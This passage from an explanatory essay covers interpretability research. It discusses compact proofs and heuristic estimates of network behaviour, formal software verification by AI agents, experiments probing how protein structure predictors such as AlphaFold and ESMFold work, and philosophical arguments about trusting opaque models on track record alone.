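An error smaller than 1 can't change a number's sign, so if the network's answer depends on one sign, the answer would nearly always be right even after ten stages. But someone who knows only the size of the errors can't prove the answer right after even one stage. For some choices of signs the errors reach the maximum, so a cleverer proof wouldn't help. The prover could multiply out all the stages to find their combined effect, but the explanation was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

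Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with just one layer. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and the main pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the pattern alone approximates the product very accurately. To avoid multiplying the matrices, they tried approximating each one separately. Splitting each matrix into a simple part and a remainder turns the product into 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. When they allowed for the worst combination of remainders, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

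The limits that Yip and colleagues could prove for their pizza networks were also far larger than the measured errors, and they attributed the gap to something they hadn't yet understood about the network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there may often be no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, better interpretability research won't make worst-case proofs useful for networks with dozens of layers.

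### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of the networks that combine rearrangements of five items. Their program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, it calculates a minimum for the idealised network's lead, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score.
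3. It calculates a maximum for how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It certifies the pair if the lead is larger than the difference.

The share of certified pairs is the guaranteed accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' own explanation, a symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving is modest because there are only 14,400 pairs, but it would grow with the size of the group.

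The coset explanation certified no pairs in any of the 100 networks. It describes when the two contributions to a unit cancel, but not how large their sum is when they don't, or exactly how the unit then changes the scores, so the program had to assume the worst case for both.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave a useful guarantee for only about half of the networks. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the combinations of points it requires. All of them still fitted the older, looser descriptions in terms of matrices and cosets. Without the failed proofs, the researchers might have believed they understood every network.

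They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation can't apply, and the effects were in the same direction as before. A network that works differently can therefore respond to the same changes in a similar way, which considerably weakens what had looked like the best evidence for the coset explanation.

However, a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Someone has to decide informally how to turn a verbal explanation into a program, so a bound of 0% may reflect a poor choice at that stage. The coset account describes real structure, and a better translation of it into a proof might give a better bound.

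### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. They cite a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu for *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The typical errors in the example above come from an argument of this kind. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, recent theories of how networks learn similarly prioritise accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

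In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on MLPs with random weights. They estimated the networks' average output over random inputs without running the networks on any of them. Their method summarises each layer's activations with quantities called cumulants. The simplest cumulants are the activations' averages and how much pairs of activations vary together, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with a summary of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate a summary of each layer in turn.

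For a network with n units in each layer, they prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, if ε is small enough, whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

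Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. A failure that occurs on one input in a billion will probably not appear in a million samples, but a summary of the whole distribution of outputs can still give an estimate of the failure's probability. Proofs and heuristic arguments are therefore most useful for the rare failures that testing misses.

But a heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee for a particular trained network. The theorem concerns the average error over many networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. Gradient descent could make errors that the method treats as unrelated add up, and the estimate might then be badly wrong without warning. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and it requires a formal description of the inputs. Researchers need to test such estimates on trained networks before anyone relies on them, preferably on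 networks small enough to count the rare failures exactly.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Writing formal proofs has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents wrote a complete machine-checkable proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because, even if they write nonsense, a small, trustworthy checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes them try again.

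In October 2026, Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Programmers often test such libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, Anthropic's model Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries wouldn't crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The project uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

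Google DeepMind has proved that the compiled encryption library used by the messaging app Signal matches its specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the part of the proof dealing with individual processor instructions is 5.3 million lines long. Earlier teams had spent years on proofs about fairly small programs.

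These guarantees cover only what the proofs state and assume. The proofs about the 123 libraries, for example, apply to programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated Linux environment. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes recounts how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the software that ran it. The proof had assumed that this software was correct. Proofs about networks can have similar gaps. Gross and colleagues reasoned about exact numbers, although computers round them, and left the effect of rounding for later work.

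### Why this doesn't yet carry over to networks

A network's code is much simpler than an encryption library's, since it is mostly multiplication and addition. But simple code may not be enough for the same AI agents to prove networks correct soon, because a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, and a compact proof also needs regularities in the weights.

Stating what counts as correct behavior can be hard even for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When a model had to work out the rule from the code, it found 8 of the bugs using informal correctness proofs. When researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21 with the same method.

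Software verifiers can often use an existing specification. "Doesn't crash" applies to almost any program, and when someone translates a program into another language, the original determines what the translation should do. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people define once how to generate the specifications for such translations, and machines then produce and verify as many translations as needed.

The specification fits on one line for small networks that add numbers or find the largest one. A specification for AlphaFold would have to give the true structure of every protein, and anyone who could write that wouldn't need AlphaFold. A proof of average accuracy would also require a formal distribution over the proteins biologists will ask about. Researchers could try to prove weaker properties, such as that the predicted atoms never overlap, but a structure can satisfy these and still be wrong.

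Proofs about even very large networks are feasible when the statement to prove is exact. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a given language model produced a given reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion weights, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 17 seconds. Each proof covers only one run, and the reply may still be false.

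A proof about all inputs has to be short compared with the number of inputs, so it must rely on structure in the weights. Programmers arrange code into functions and loops, which lets one argument cover every pass through a loop. Nobody arranges a network's weights this way. AI agents can write millions of lines of proof, but they can't check every possible protein sequence. They would have to find regularities in the weights, which theorists expect to be hard in general, and a network trained on a random table may have none.

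AI agents could still help with the search. A program like Wu and colleagues' never certifies a wrong answer, however bad the explanation it receives, so researchers could let agents propose thousands of explanations of a network without having to trust them. They would keep whichever explanation gives the best bound for the computation it requires. This would work best for networks with a clear specification and few layers. For protein structure predictors, researchers have to rely on experiments instead.

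## What protein structure predictors have learned

A structure predictor could find the right shape by scoring how well a shape suits a sequence, by matching the sequence to a type of fold from its training data, or by reproducing a particular structure it has stored. For a typical protein, with many relatives and one stable shape, these methods would usually give the same answer. Researchers have therefore tested predictors on proteins without their relatives, proteins with damaging mutations and proteins with two shapes. Some have also edited a network's activations partway through a prediction.

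### Inside a structure predictor

ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from a single sequence. The protein language model ESM-2 first turns the sequence into a *sequence representation* s, with one vector for each residue. The network also keeps a *pair representation* z, with one vector for every pair of residues. A protein of 100 residues has 100 vectors in s and 10,000 in z. At the start, z contains only information about the residues' positions along the chain.

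The *folding trunk* then updates both representations in 48 successive blocks, and a structure module turns the result into coordinates. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, describe what happens in each block:

1. Attention moves information between residues. The attention score for residues i and j is the usual comparison of their vectors plus a number calculated from z_ij, so the pair representation influences which residues exchange information.
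2. The sequence representation writes into the pair representation. The block computes vectors u_i and v_j from s_i and s_j, then uses their entry-by-entry products and differences to update z_ij.
3. The pair vectors update one another in triangles. The vector for i and j changes according to the vectors that link i and j to every third residue k.

MLPs also transform both representations in each block. The products in the second step let the network compare two residues. If one entry of u and v stood for charge, for example, the product would be positive for like charges and negative for opposite ones.

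Other predictors follow a similar plan. OpenFold is an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and Boltz-1 resembles its successor, AlphaFold 3:

| | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One sequence | MSA | MSA |
| Trunk | 48 blocks | 48 blocks | A short MSA module, then 48 blocks |
| Sequence writes into pairs | In every block | In every block | Only in the MSA module |
| Coordinates come from | Structure module | Structure module | Diffusion module, which gradually removes noise from random positions |

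Many predictors also *recycle*, which means that they feed their results back in and run the trunk again.

We can't tell from a network's design alone which parts it relies on after training. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) removed one kind of component at a time from OpenFold and measured its accuracy on 154 proteins. They used the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually above 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. Removing the attention that operates on triangles, which is meant to keep distances consistent, made little difference for most proteins. The median loss was 0.089 when the only attention left was the kind that runs along the columns of the alignment of related protein sequences, compared with 0.829 when the MLPs that process the alignment were removed. The network evidently depends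 heavily on evolutionary information, but these results don't show what it does with that information.

### Three hypotheses

- According to the *energy hypothesis*, the network has learned an approximate score for how well a shape suits a sequence, and it looks for a shape that scores well. It should then be able to judge a shape without any related sequences, and its prediction should change when mutations make the old shape unstable.
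- According to the *fold recognition hypothesis*, the network uses clues from related proteins to pick out a type of fold that it has learned. A few informative relatives should be enough, and mutations should matter little while the relatives still point to the same fold.
- According to the *memorisation hypothesis*, the network has stored particular structures and reproduces them for similar sequences. It should do much better on structures from its training data than on others.

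One network could do all of these things, on different proteins or at different stages of a prediction.

### Judging a structure without relatives

A protein in a cell generally folds into a shape with low free energy, but there are far too many possible shapes to check, even if the energy of any shape could be calculated. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function and needs the alignment mainly to find the right region to search. They use "energy" loosely, for any score that is best near the true structure, and don't claim that the network calculates a thermodynamic quantity.

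To test this, they used AlphaFold's option to accept a known structure as a template. They took 133 proteins, each with thousands of *decoys*, or candidate structures of varying quality. For each decoy, they gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and the decoy as a template, but no alignment. They blanked out the decoy's sequence and removed most of its side-chain atoms, since these could have revealed the sequence. They then scored the decoy by multiplying three numbers: the pLDDT of AlphaFold's output, AlphaFold's estimate of that output's TM-score, and the actual TM-score between the output and the decoy.

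| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without a template or an alignment, AlphaFold's own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. It could recognise a good structure but usually couldn't find one. Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested it on proteins from the 2020 blind competition, where it beat every ranking method that had entered. They then used its confidence to guide a wider search for structures, which raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, still without an alignment.

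These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 contains a scoring function that works without related sequences, but weaker evidence that the function resembles physics. A network might also rank decoys well if it had learned which local shapes short stretches of sequence usually form and how those shapes usually pack together.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked for signs of the energy landscape in the weights themselves. The method replaces each table of weights W in the first d blocks of the trunk with

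new W = λ × G(W)

where G blends each weight slightly with its neighbours and λ shrinks the result, for instance to 75% of its original size. As this treatment reached more blocks, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and very stable protein, came apart. Its contacts broke in the same order as in decades of unfolding experiments. Random noise of the same size produced broken chains instead.

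The match is suggestive, but it comes from one unusually well-studied protein. The contacts that hold a protein together most firmly may also be the ones that evolution conserves most strictly, so a network that relied on evolutionary evidence might lose them last too. Mehta also had to cut the alignment well below its normal size, because a fuller alignment suppressed the effect. The method's results on two other proteins were less encouraging. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, five versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different landscapes. KaiB, a protein from a bacterial clock, has two known folds, and none of the five versions recovered the one that AlphaFold normally misses.

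### Proteins that switch folds

KaiB is one of a small class of *fold-switching* proteins. Another is RfaH, which helps control gene activity in bacteria. One end of RfaH is normally a bundle of α-helices, in which the chain coils like a spring. When RfaH binds to its partners, that end refolds into a β-sheet, in which stretched-out strands lie side by side. An accurate energy function should give good scores to both shapes.

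In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins whose two folds were probably both in AlphaFold 2's training data. They used several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, along with methods that alter the alignment to encourage varied predictions. Among more than 280,000 predicted structures, they found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins (35%). AlphaFold 3 on its own predicted both folds for 7.

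The confidence scores were often higher for the wrong structures. With the most successful method that alters the alignment, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked predictions. Chakravarty and colleagues also used AlphaFold 2 to rank the two real folds of each protein, with the template approach that had worked well on decoys. It ranked the lower-energy fold higher 50% of the time, no better than chance.

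This is evidence against the model having learned a precise energy function, but it is consistent with the decoy results, because telling a real structure from a faulty one is much easier than telling which of two real structures is slightly more stable. The failure to produce both folds is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AlphaFold was trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, not a full range of shapes.

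To test for memorisation, Chakravarty and colleagues ran AlphaFold on seven proteins whose alternative structures weren't in the training data. In about 280,000 more predictions, it succeeded on only one of the proteins, the one most similar to the familiar version of RfaH. One of the failures was BCCIPα, a human protein that shares 80% of its sequence with the related protein BCCIPβ but has a completely different known structure. AlphaFold often predicted BCCIPβ's structure for BCCIPα and never predicted the correct one.

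Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of the switching end of RfaH, without an alignment of related sequences or recycling. All 25 predictions were helical bundles, the shape this piece takes in the complete protein at rest, but in the laboratory the isolated piece folds into a sheet. For XCL1, a human immune protein, the methods that relied on an alignment missed its two-chain form, but AlphaFold 2 predicted it correctly from the sequence alone. The researchers infer that the network had stored these structures in training.

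Retraining gives a more direct test of this inference. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) discusses CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained by Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé. For proteins with more than one shape, they left the alternative shapes out of the training data. CFold predicted 57% of the omitted shapes, mostly where the difference between shapes was small or moderate, but it systematically failed on fold-switchers. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues had argued that small groups of related sequences carry enough evolutionary information for AlphaFold 2 to find both folds. Lee and Porter, who also worked on the 2024 study, ran CFold on 12 such groups, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched the experimental structures. They conclude that AlphaFold 2 succeeded on these groups because its training data included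 the structures.

However, CFold weakens the argument that the single-sequence predictions show memorisation. It was trained without RfaH's alternative shape, which appears to be the helical one, yet Lee and Porter report that it too predicts a helical bundle from the isolated end of RfaH. If the omitted shape was the helical one, a network can predict those helices without having memorised them, perhaps because short stretches of the sequence resemble helices in other proteins. The retraining results are therefore better evidence for memorisation than those predictions.

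### What AlphaFold 3 gets from an alignment

Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, studied 400 proteins whose structures became public after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. Half had sequences less than 30% similar to anything in those data. AlphaFold 3's predictions had an average TM-score of 0.94 against the real structures with alignments and 0.54 without them. Scores differed very little between familiar and unfamiliar proteins, so AlphaFold 3 can't depend mainly on having stored a structure for a similar sequence.

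AlphaFold 3 must use more from an alignment than pairs of columns that vary together, biologists' usual explanation of why alignments help, because it needs so few sequences. Feldman and Skolnick replaced full alignments with one, five or ten related sequences for 61 proteins. Even one distant relative helped considerably, although a single comparison can't show whether two columns vary together. Ten relatives that were more than 80% identical to the protein barely helped, and 100 sequences from unrelated proteins were no better than none. In a larger test on 183 proteins, structures predicted from ten moderately distant relatives had an average TM-score of 0.92 when compared with those predicted from the full alignment.

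Distant relatives are probably useful because they show which residues have stayed the same as the proteins evolved. If two proteins share only a quarter of their residues, the unchanged ones are likely to be important for the structure, whereas at 90% most are unchanged simply because they have had little time to change. AlphaFold 3's predicted contacts fit this explanation. It recovered 67.5% of the long-range contacts between unchanged residues when given one distant relative, and 31.5% when given one close relative.

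Mutations give another way to separate the hypotheses. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tests the models on 200 proteins and protein complexes with residues changed to be as disruptive as possible, for instance by replacing small water-avoiding residues near the middle of the chain with large water-attracting ones. With 40% of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 still gave single-chain proteins the same overall fold on average. With 20% changed, its average ranking score, a measure of confidence, was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for high confidence. ESMFold's predictions changed much more between 20% and 40%.

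Nobody made these mutant proteins, so the experiment doesn't show what shape each would take, but so many damaging changes probably wouldn't leave most of the folds intact. A network that relied mainly on the energy of the given sequence should have responded to fewer mutations. The fold recognition hypothesis explains the result because the relatives in the alignment still indicate the original fold. Feldman and Skolnick found that when they removed the alignment, mutating 10% of the residues substantially changed the internal representations.

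The same study tracked how the representations change during a prediction. The researchers trained probes at four points, from before the network had fully processed the alignment to the end of the last recycling pass. Over these points, the R² for predicting AlphaFold 3's overall confidence from the pair representation rose from 0.34 to 0.86. They then patched the final pair representation from a nearly perfect prediction into poor predictions of unrelated proteins. The network's predicted distances between residues became much more definite, even though the new pattern came from a different protein. Editing the representation can thus make the network more certain without making it more accurate. Testing is needed to establish how well its confidence scores match real accuracy in normal use.

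An earlier version of *AlphaInterp* concluded that AlphaFold 3 "is a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm", while the later version says only that the model seems to work like one. The caution is sensible, because the study's "unfamiliar" proteins are those with unfamiliar sequences. A protein with a new sequence may still have a well-known fold, so these tests can't show how AlphaFold 3 would handle a new fold.

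### Turning a helix into a hairpin

All these experiments except the patching change a network's input or weights and measure the effect on its output. Lu and colleagues intervened on the activations instead, to find out when ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 determine a shape and what information they use. They studied what leads the models to predict one of two small structures, either a pair of helices joined by a turn or a *β-hairpin*, which is two strands that run side by side in opposite directions with a short loop between them.

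The researchers chose 200 target proteins and drew donors from about 130,000 regions of other proteins. In a typical experiment, the target contained helices and the donor a hairpin. They ran both through the trunk, copied the donor's activations for a region of 15 to 20 residues into the target, and checked whether the target's output now contained a hairpin there. They also did the reverse. When they replaced both of the trunk's representations in all 48 blocks, about 40% of roughly 10,000 experiments produced the donor's structure.

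Next, they took the roughly 4,000 successful pairs and replaced only one representation in a single block. Patching the sequence representation worked best at the very start, succeeding around 40% of the time, and had little effect after about the eighth block. Patching the pair representation worked only later, from about block 25 in ESMFold and OpenFold, with a peak near block 35. All three networks depended first on the sequence representation and later on the pair representation.

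The early success is unsurprising in itself, because replacing the sequence representation before the first block is close to changing the amino acids in the input. What happened to the information afterwards is more revealing. Lu and colleagues measured how far the pair representation had moved from the target's towards the donor's:

α = (z_patched − z_target) · (z_donor − z_target) / |z_donor − z_target|²

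Here α is 0 if the patched representation matches the target's and 1 if it matches the donor's. After a patch to ESMFold's sequence representation at the start of the trunk, α rose quickly over about ten blocks. It didn't rise if the researchers stopped the sequence representation from writing into the pair representation during those blocks. Blocking this route early also reduced the number of hairpins almost to zero, whereas blocking it after block 12 didn't reduce it. Blocking the opposite route, from pairs to sequence, made little difference in the early blocks. So the network copies the information it needs from the sequence representation into the pair representation near the start of the trunk.

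### Charge and distance

Lu and colleagues suspected that electric charge was part of this information, because opposite charges on facing strands often help to hold a hairpin together. They averaged the activations for positively charged residues and for negatively charged ones and took the difference as a charge direction, v. They then steered about 500 helical regions in each network:

new s = s + αv for residues in one helix
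new s = s − αv for residues in the other

The change, three standard deviations in size, turned some of the helices into hairpins in all three networks, mainly when applied in early blocks. In ESMFold, giving both strands of existing hairpins the same charge pushed the strands about 10 ångströms further apart. In small proteins, the distance changed smoothly with the amount of charge added. A general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to produce such specific effects.

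In the late stage, the pair representation works like an approximate map of distances. Lu and colleagues trained linear probes on 400 proteins to predict the distance between two residues from z_ij and tested them on another 200. The probes did badly at the start of the trunk, where z contains little more than positions along the chain, but reached an R² of about 0.9 in the late blocks of all three networks. The low score at the start shows that the probes couldn't work out the distances from position alone. Feldman and Skolnick reached only 0.47 with a similar probe on AlphaFold 3, so the figure depends on the network, the proteins or the details of the probe.

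The distance map affects the predicted structure. When Lu and colleagues used the probe's direction to set the distance between the two halves of a helical region to 5.5 ångströms, the usual spacing between strands, the model predicted hairpins. This worked best in the middle-to-late blocks. Scaling up the whole pair representation before the structure module made the predicted protein expand, and scaling it down made the protein shrink.

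Steering distance required a push of 20 standard deviations, far outside the range of normal activations. A push that large might work even along a direction the network doesn't normally use, so steering is stronger evidence for charge than for distance. The patching results and the scaling experiment also support the distance map, however.

### Swapping representations between networks

If the three networks organise their pair representations similarly, activations from one should work in another after a suitable conversion. For each block, Lu and colleagues rescaled the representations from ESMFold and one of the other networks, then found the rotation that best aligned them. After the first few blocks, the converted representations matched ESMFold's with an R² of about 0.9 for OpenFold and about 0.75 for Boltz-1. When the researchers scrambled which residue pairs corresponded, R² fell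 to almost zero.

They then patched converted hairpins from each network into ESMFold:

| Donor network | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| ESMFold itself | About 22% |
| OpenFold | About 15% |
| Boltz-1 | About 10% |

The patches worked only in ESMFold's late blocks, as ESMFold's own pair patches did. This is good evidence that the networks store distances in similar ways and can use one another's representations of them, but not that they have found how proteins fold in nature. All three learned from experimentally determined structures and keep separate representations for residues and pairs, which could make them similar even if none of them works the way nature does.

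The account covers only hairpins and helices within stretches of 12 to 25 residues, and distant parts of a protein may come together by a different mechanism. The researchers turned recycling off, which made little difference for the short proteins they studied. ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 gave the altered structures low pLDDT scores, and some of the structures had broken chains or atoms too close together. The researchers looked for amino acid sequences that would fold into these structures and found none. The patches show what drives the network's output, but sometimes by pushing the network into states that no real protein would produce.

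The sequence representation loses its influence by about block 10, but patching the pair representation in a single block has little effect until about block 25. The steps that turn chemical information into distances probably lie largely between these blocks, and nobody has yet described them.

*How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* (2026) complicates the account of Boltz-1, which can also predict a protein together with the molecules bound to it (co-folding). The paper's probes suggest that the MSA module largely supplies the distances within a chain before the main blocks begin, and that those blocks then gradually build up the distances between chains. For a single protein, much of the late stage in Boltz-1 may therefore consist of refining distances that came from the alignment.

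### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders have given a broader but less detailed view of the same networks. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained them on five blocks of ESMFold's trunk and used a language model to name the 8,567 resulting features. In the pair representation, 91% of the features concerned geometry, compared with 57% in the sequence representation. Adding the trunk's features to what ESM-2 already provides raised the score for detecting touching residues from 0.636 to 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It hardly improved the detection of active sites or buried residues. This supports the view that the trunk mainly works out relations between residues.

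They also traced which items influence which. Removing an item changed its supposed partner in a later block 1.42 times as much as a matched control did, a real but modest effect. They report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. That figure is a poor measure of faithfulness, since a network can take a step that makes no biochemical sense. One of the rejected links runs from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. That link might be an error in the explanation or a shortcut that the network uses.

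In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. They could partly reproduce these binding predictions using 291 of 16,384 items (R² = 0.528). Most of the ten items with the greatest influence responded to the small molecule, and the researchers couldn't name them because such molecules have few labels. A lack of existing knowledge limits the explanation here, as it did for multiplication before researchers thought of discrete logarithms.

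Another study, *bish-bash-fold* (2026), sorted items from the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 by whether they depended on the alignment, the sequence or neither. The last group reflects what the network tends to produce whatever its input. The researchers found items of all three kinds, which suggests that the three hypotheses describe tendencies that coexist.

### Which hypotheses the evidence can separate

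AlphaFold 3 does about as well on unfamiliar sequences as on familiar ones, so memorisation can't explain most of its success. Memorisation does seem to explain many of the cases in which AlphaFold 2 finds a protein's second fold. The results on mutations and alignments make it unlikely that either network mainly calculates the energy of the sequence it receives. AlphaFold 2 can still assess structures when it is given no related sequences, so it has learned something general about which sequences suit which shapes.

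The evidence doesn't yet show whether the predictors have learned a rough energy function or a very flexible kind of fold recognition. Roney and Ovchinnikov define energy so loosely that a score for how closely a sequence and a shape resemble familiar combinations would count. The charge experiments don't settle the question either. Opposite charges attract, but they also often face each other in known structures, so a network could have learned the pattern without representing anything like a force.

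A better test would be to train a network on data that excludes certain folds, then have it rank decoys for proteins with those folds. Its rankings should get worse if its score is based on familiar folds, but not if the score is based on general physics. Researchers could also make some of the mutant proteins and compare their real structures with the network's scores without an alignment. The answer may differ between predictors, since mutations change ESMFold's predictions much more than AlphaFold 3's.

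### Compared with modular addition

The four tests for understanding show how far the account of structure predictors lags behind the account of the addition network:

| Test | Addition network | Folding trunks |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A formula matches the activations at several stages, and ablations support it | Patching and steering support the roles of charge and distance in small structures |
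| Complete | Largely, with a gap in how the MLP multiplies | Most of the computation is unexplained, including how chemistry becomes geometry |
| Short | Four steps | Two stages, each covering many blocks |
| Usable for working out changes | Gives the answer to any sum and the effect of removing a frequency | Gives the direction of some changes, but no structures |

Someone who knows the formula for addition can work out the network's answer to 100 + 50 by hand, but everything Lu and colleagues found isn't enough to work out the position of a single atom. A reader of their work could predict that opposite charges will tend to draw two strands together in the structure predictor's output, but not whether a particular region will become a hairpin. Even replacing every activation in the region produced a hairpin only about 40% of the time.

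Researchers also lack the complete set of answers and ready-made mathematics they had for modular addition. Biology has supplied some of the quantities to look for, such as charge, distance and contact, and researchers have found all three inside the networks. Any quantities that biologists have never named would be much harder to find.

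## Trust based on track record alone

Nobody can yet work out by hand where AlphaFold will put an atom, but biologists use its predictions constantly. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool report in *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) that 1.6 million people had visited the public database of predictions by January 2024. Very few of those visitors can have studied the network's weights, so most had only its track record to judge it by.

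Whether a model's track record is enough depends on what people do with its predictions. *Relying* on a model means acting on its output. *Trusting* it means expecting the output to be right, with enough confidence not to check it. *Warrant* is what makes that expectation reasonable.

People often rely on a model without trusting it. A crystallographer measures how X-rays scatter from a crystal, but the measurement leaves out some information needed to reconstruct the molecule, and a good guess at the structure can fill the gap. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a test in which AlphaFold's predictions were good enough guesses for 208 of 215 structures that experimenters had solved by harder methods. If a guess is bad, the calculation usually fails, so the crystallographer loses only some time. A chemist who spends a year making molecules to fit a predicted pocket has to trust the prediction,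 and needs much more reason to believe it.

### The reliabilist argument

Reliabilism comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, and the version that matters here has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.
2. If a belief results from a reliable process, it is justified, whether or not the believer knows how the process works.
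3. This model is reliable for questions of a certain kind.
4. So someone who accepts the model's answer to a question of that kind has a justified belief.

The word "tends" in premise 1 rules out luck. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by accident, which gives no reason to expect another, but if a reliable machine made the good cup, the next will probably be good too.

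Premise 2 is plausible because people had justified beliefs about what they saw long before anyone understood the eye. Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3. In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified as long as the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody has evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, because it can't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their methods. They want reasons for thinking a computation is reliable, and reasons for trusting the methods that supplied those reasons. For example, nobody should believe a segregation simulation's results if its random number generator produces patterns. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

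Durán and Formanek developed their theory for computer simulations, and not all of it carries over to trained networks. One of their strongest grounds for belief is verification, which means checking that a program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model behind it. A climate simulation has such equations, but nobody wrote any for the rule a network learns, so verification can find a bug in the code that runs the network but not a mistake in the rule. Trust in the network therefore has to rest mostly on validation, the comparison of results with measurements. They regard expert knowledge as a weak ground by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

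### Drugs and theorems

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They trust both drugs because of experience and trials. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by acting on a wrong explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

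Reliabilists can use this history to argue that it is inconsistent to accept unexplained drugs but reject unexplained models. If an opaque model detects more cancers than an explainable one, insisting on the explainable one means missing more cancers. Some writers have called this insistence a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge.

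I think the comparison with drugs shows that trust doesn't always require an explanation, but it doesn't support trusting a model in general. A trial tests a drug at a certain dose for a certain condition, so success against headaches doesn't show that the drug treats asthma. Trials also assign treatments at random, so they measure the effect of giving the drug. The usual test of a predictive model measures only how often its predictions match past outcomes, and outcomes may change once doctors act on the predictions.

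Another way to use an opaque model is to take suggestions from it and justify them by other means. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, illustrates this with the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature, σ, but didn't know how. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there probably was a connection. They then found that three of the measurements affected the predictions most. Mathematicians used these to define a new quantity, the slope, and to guess at a formula. They found counterexamples to their first guess, revised it and proved that, for some constant c, every knot K of a large class satisfies

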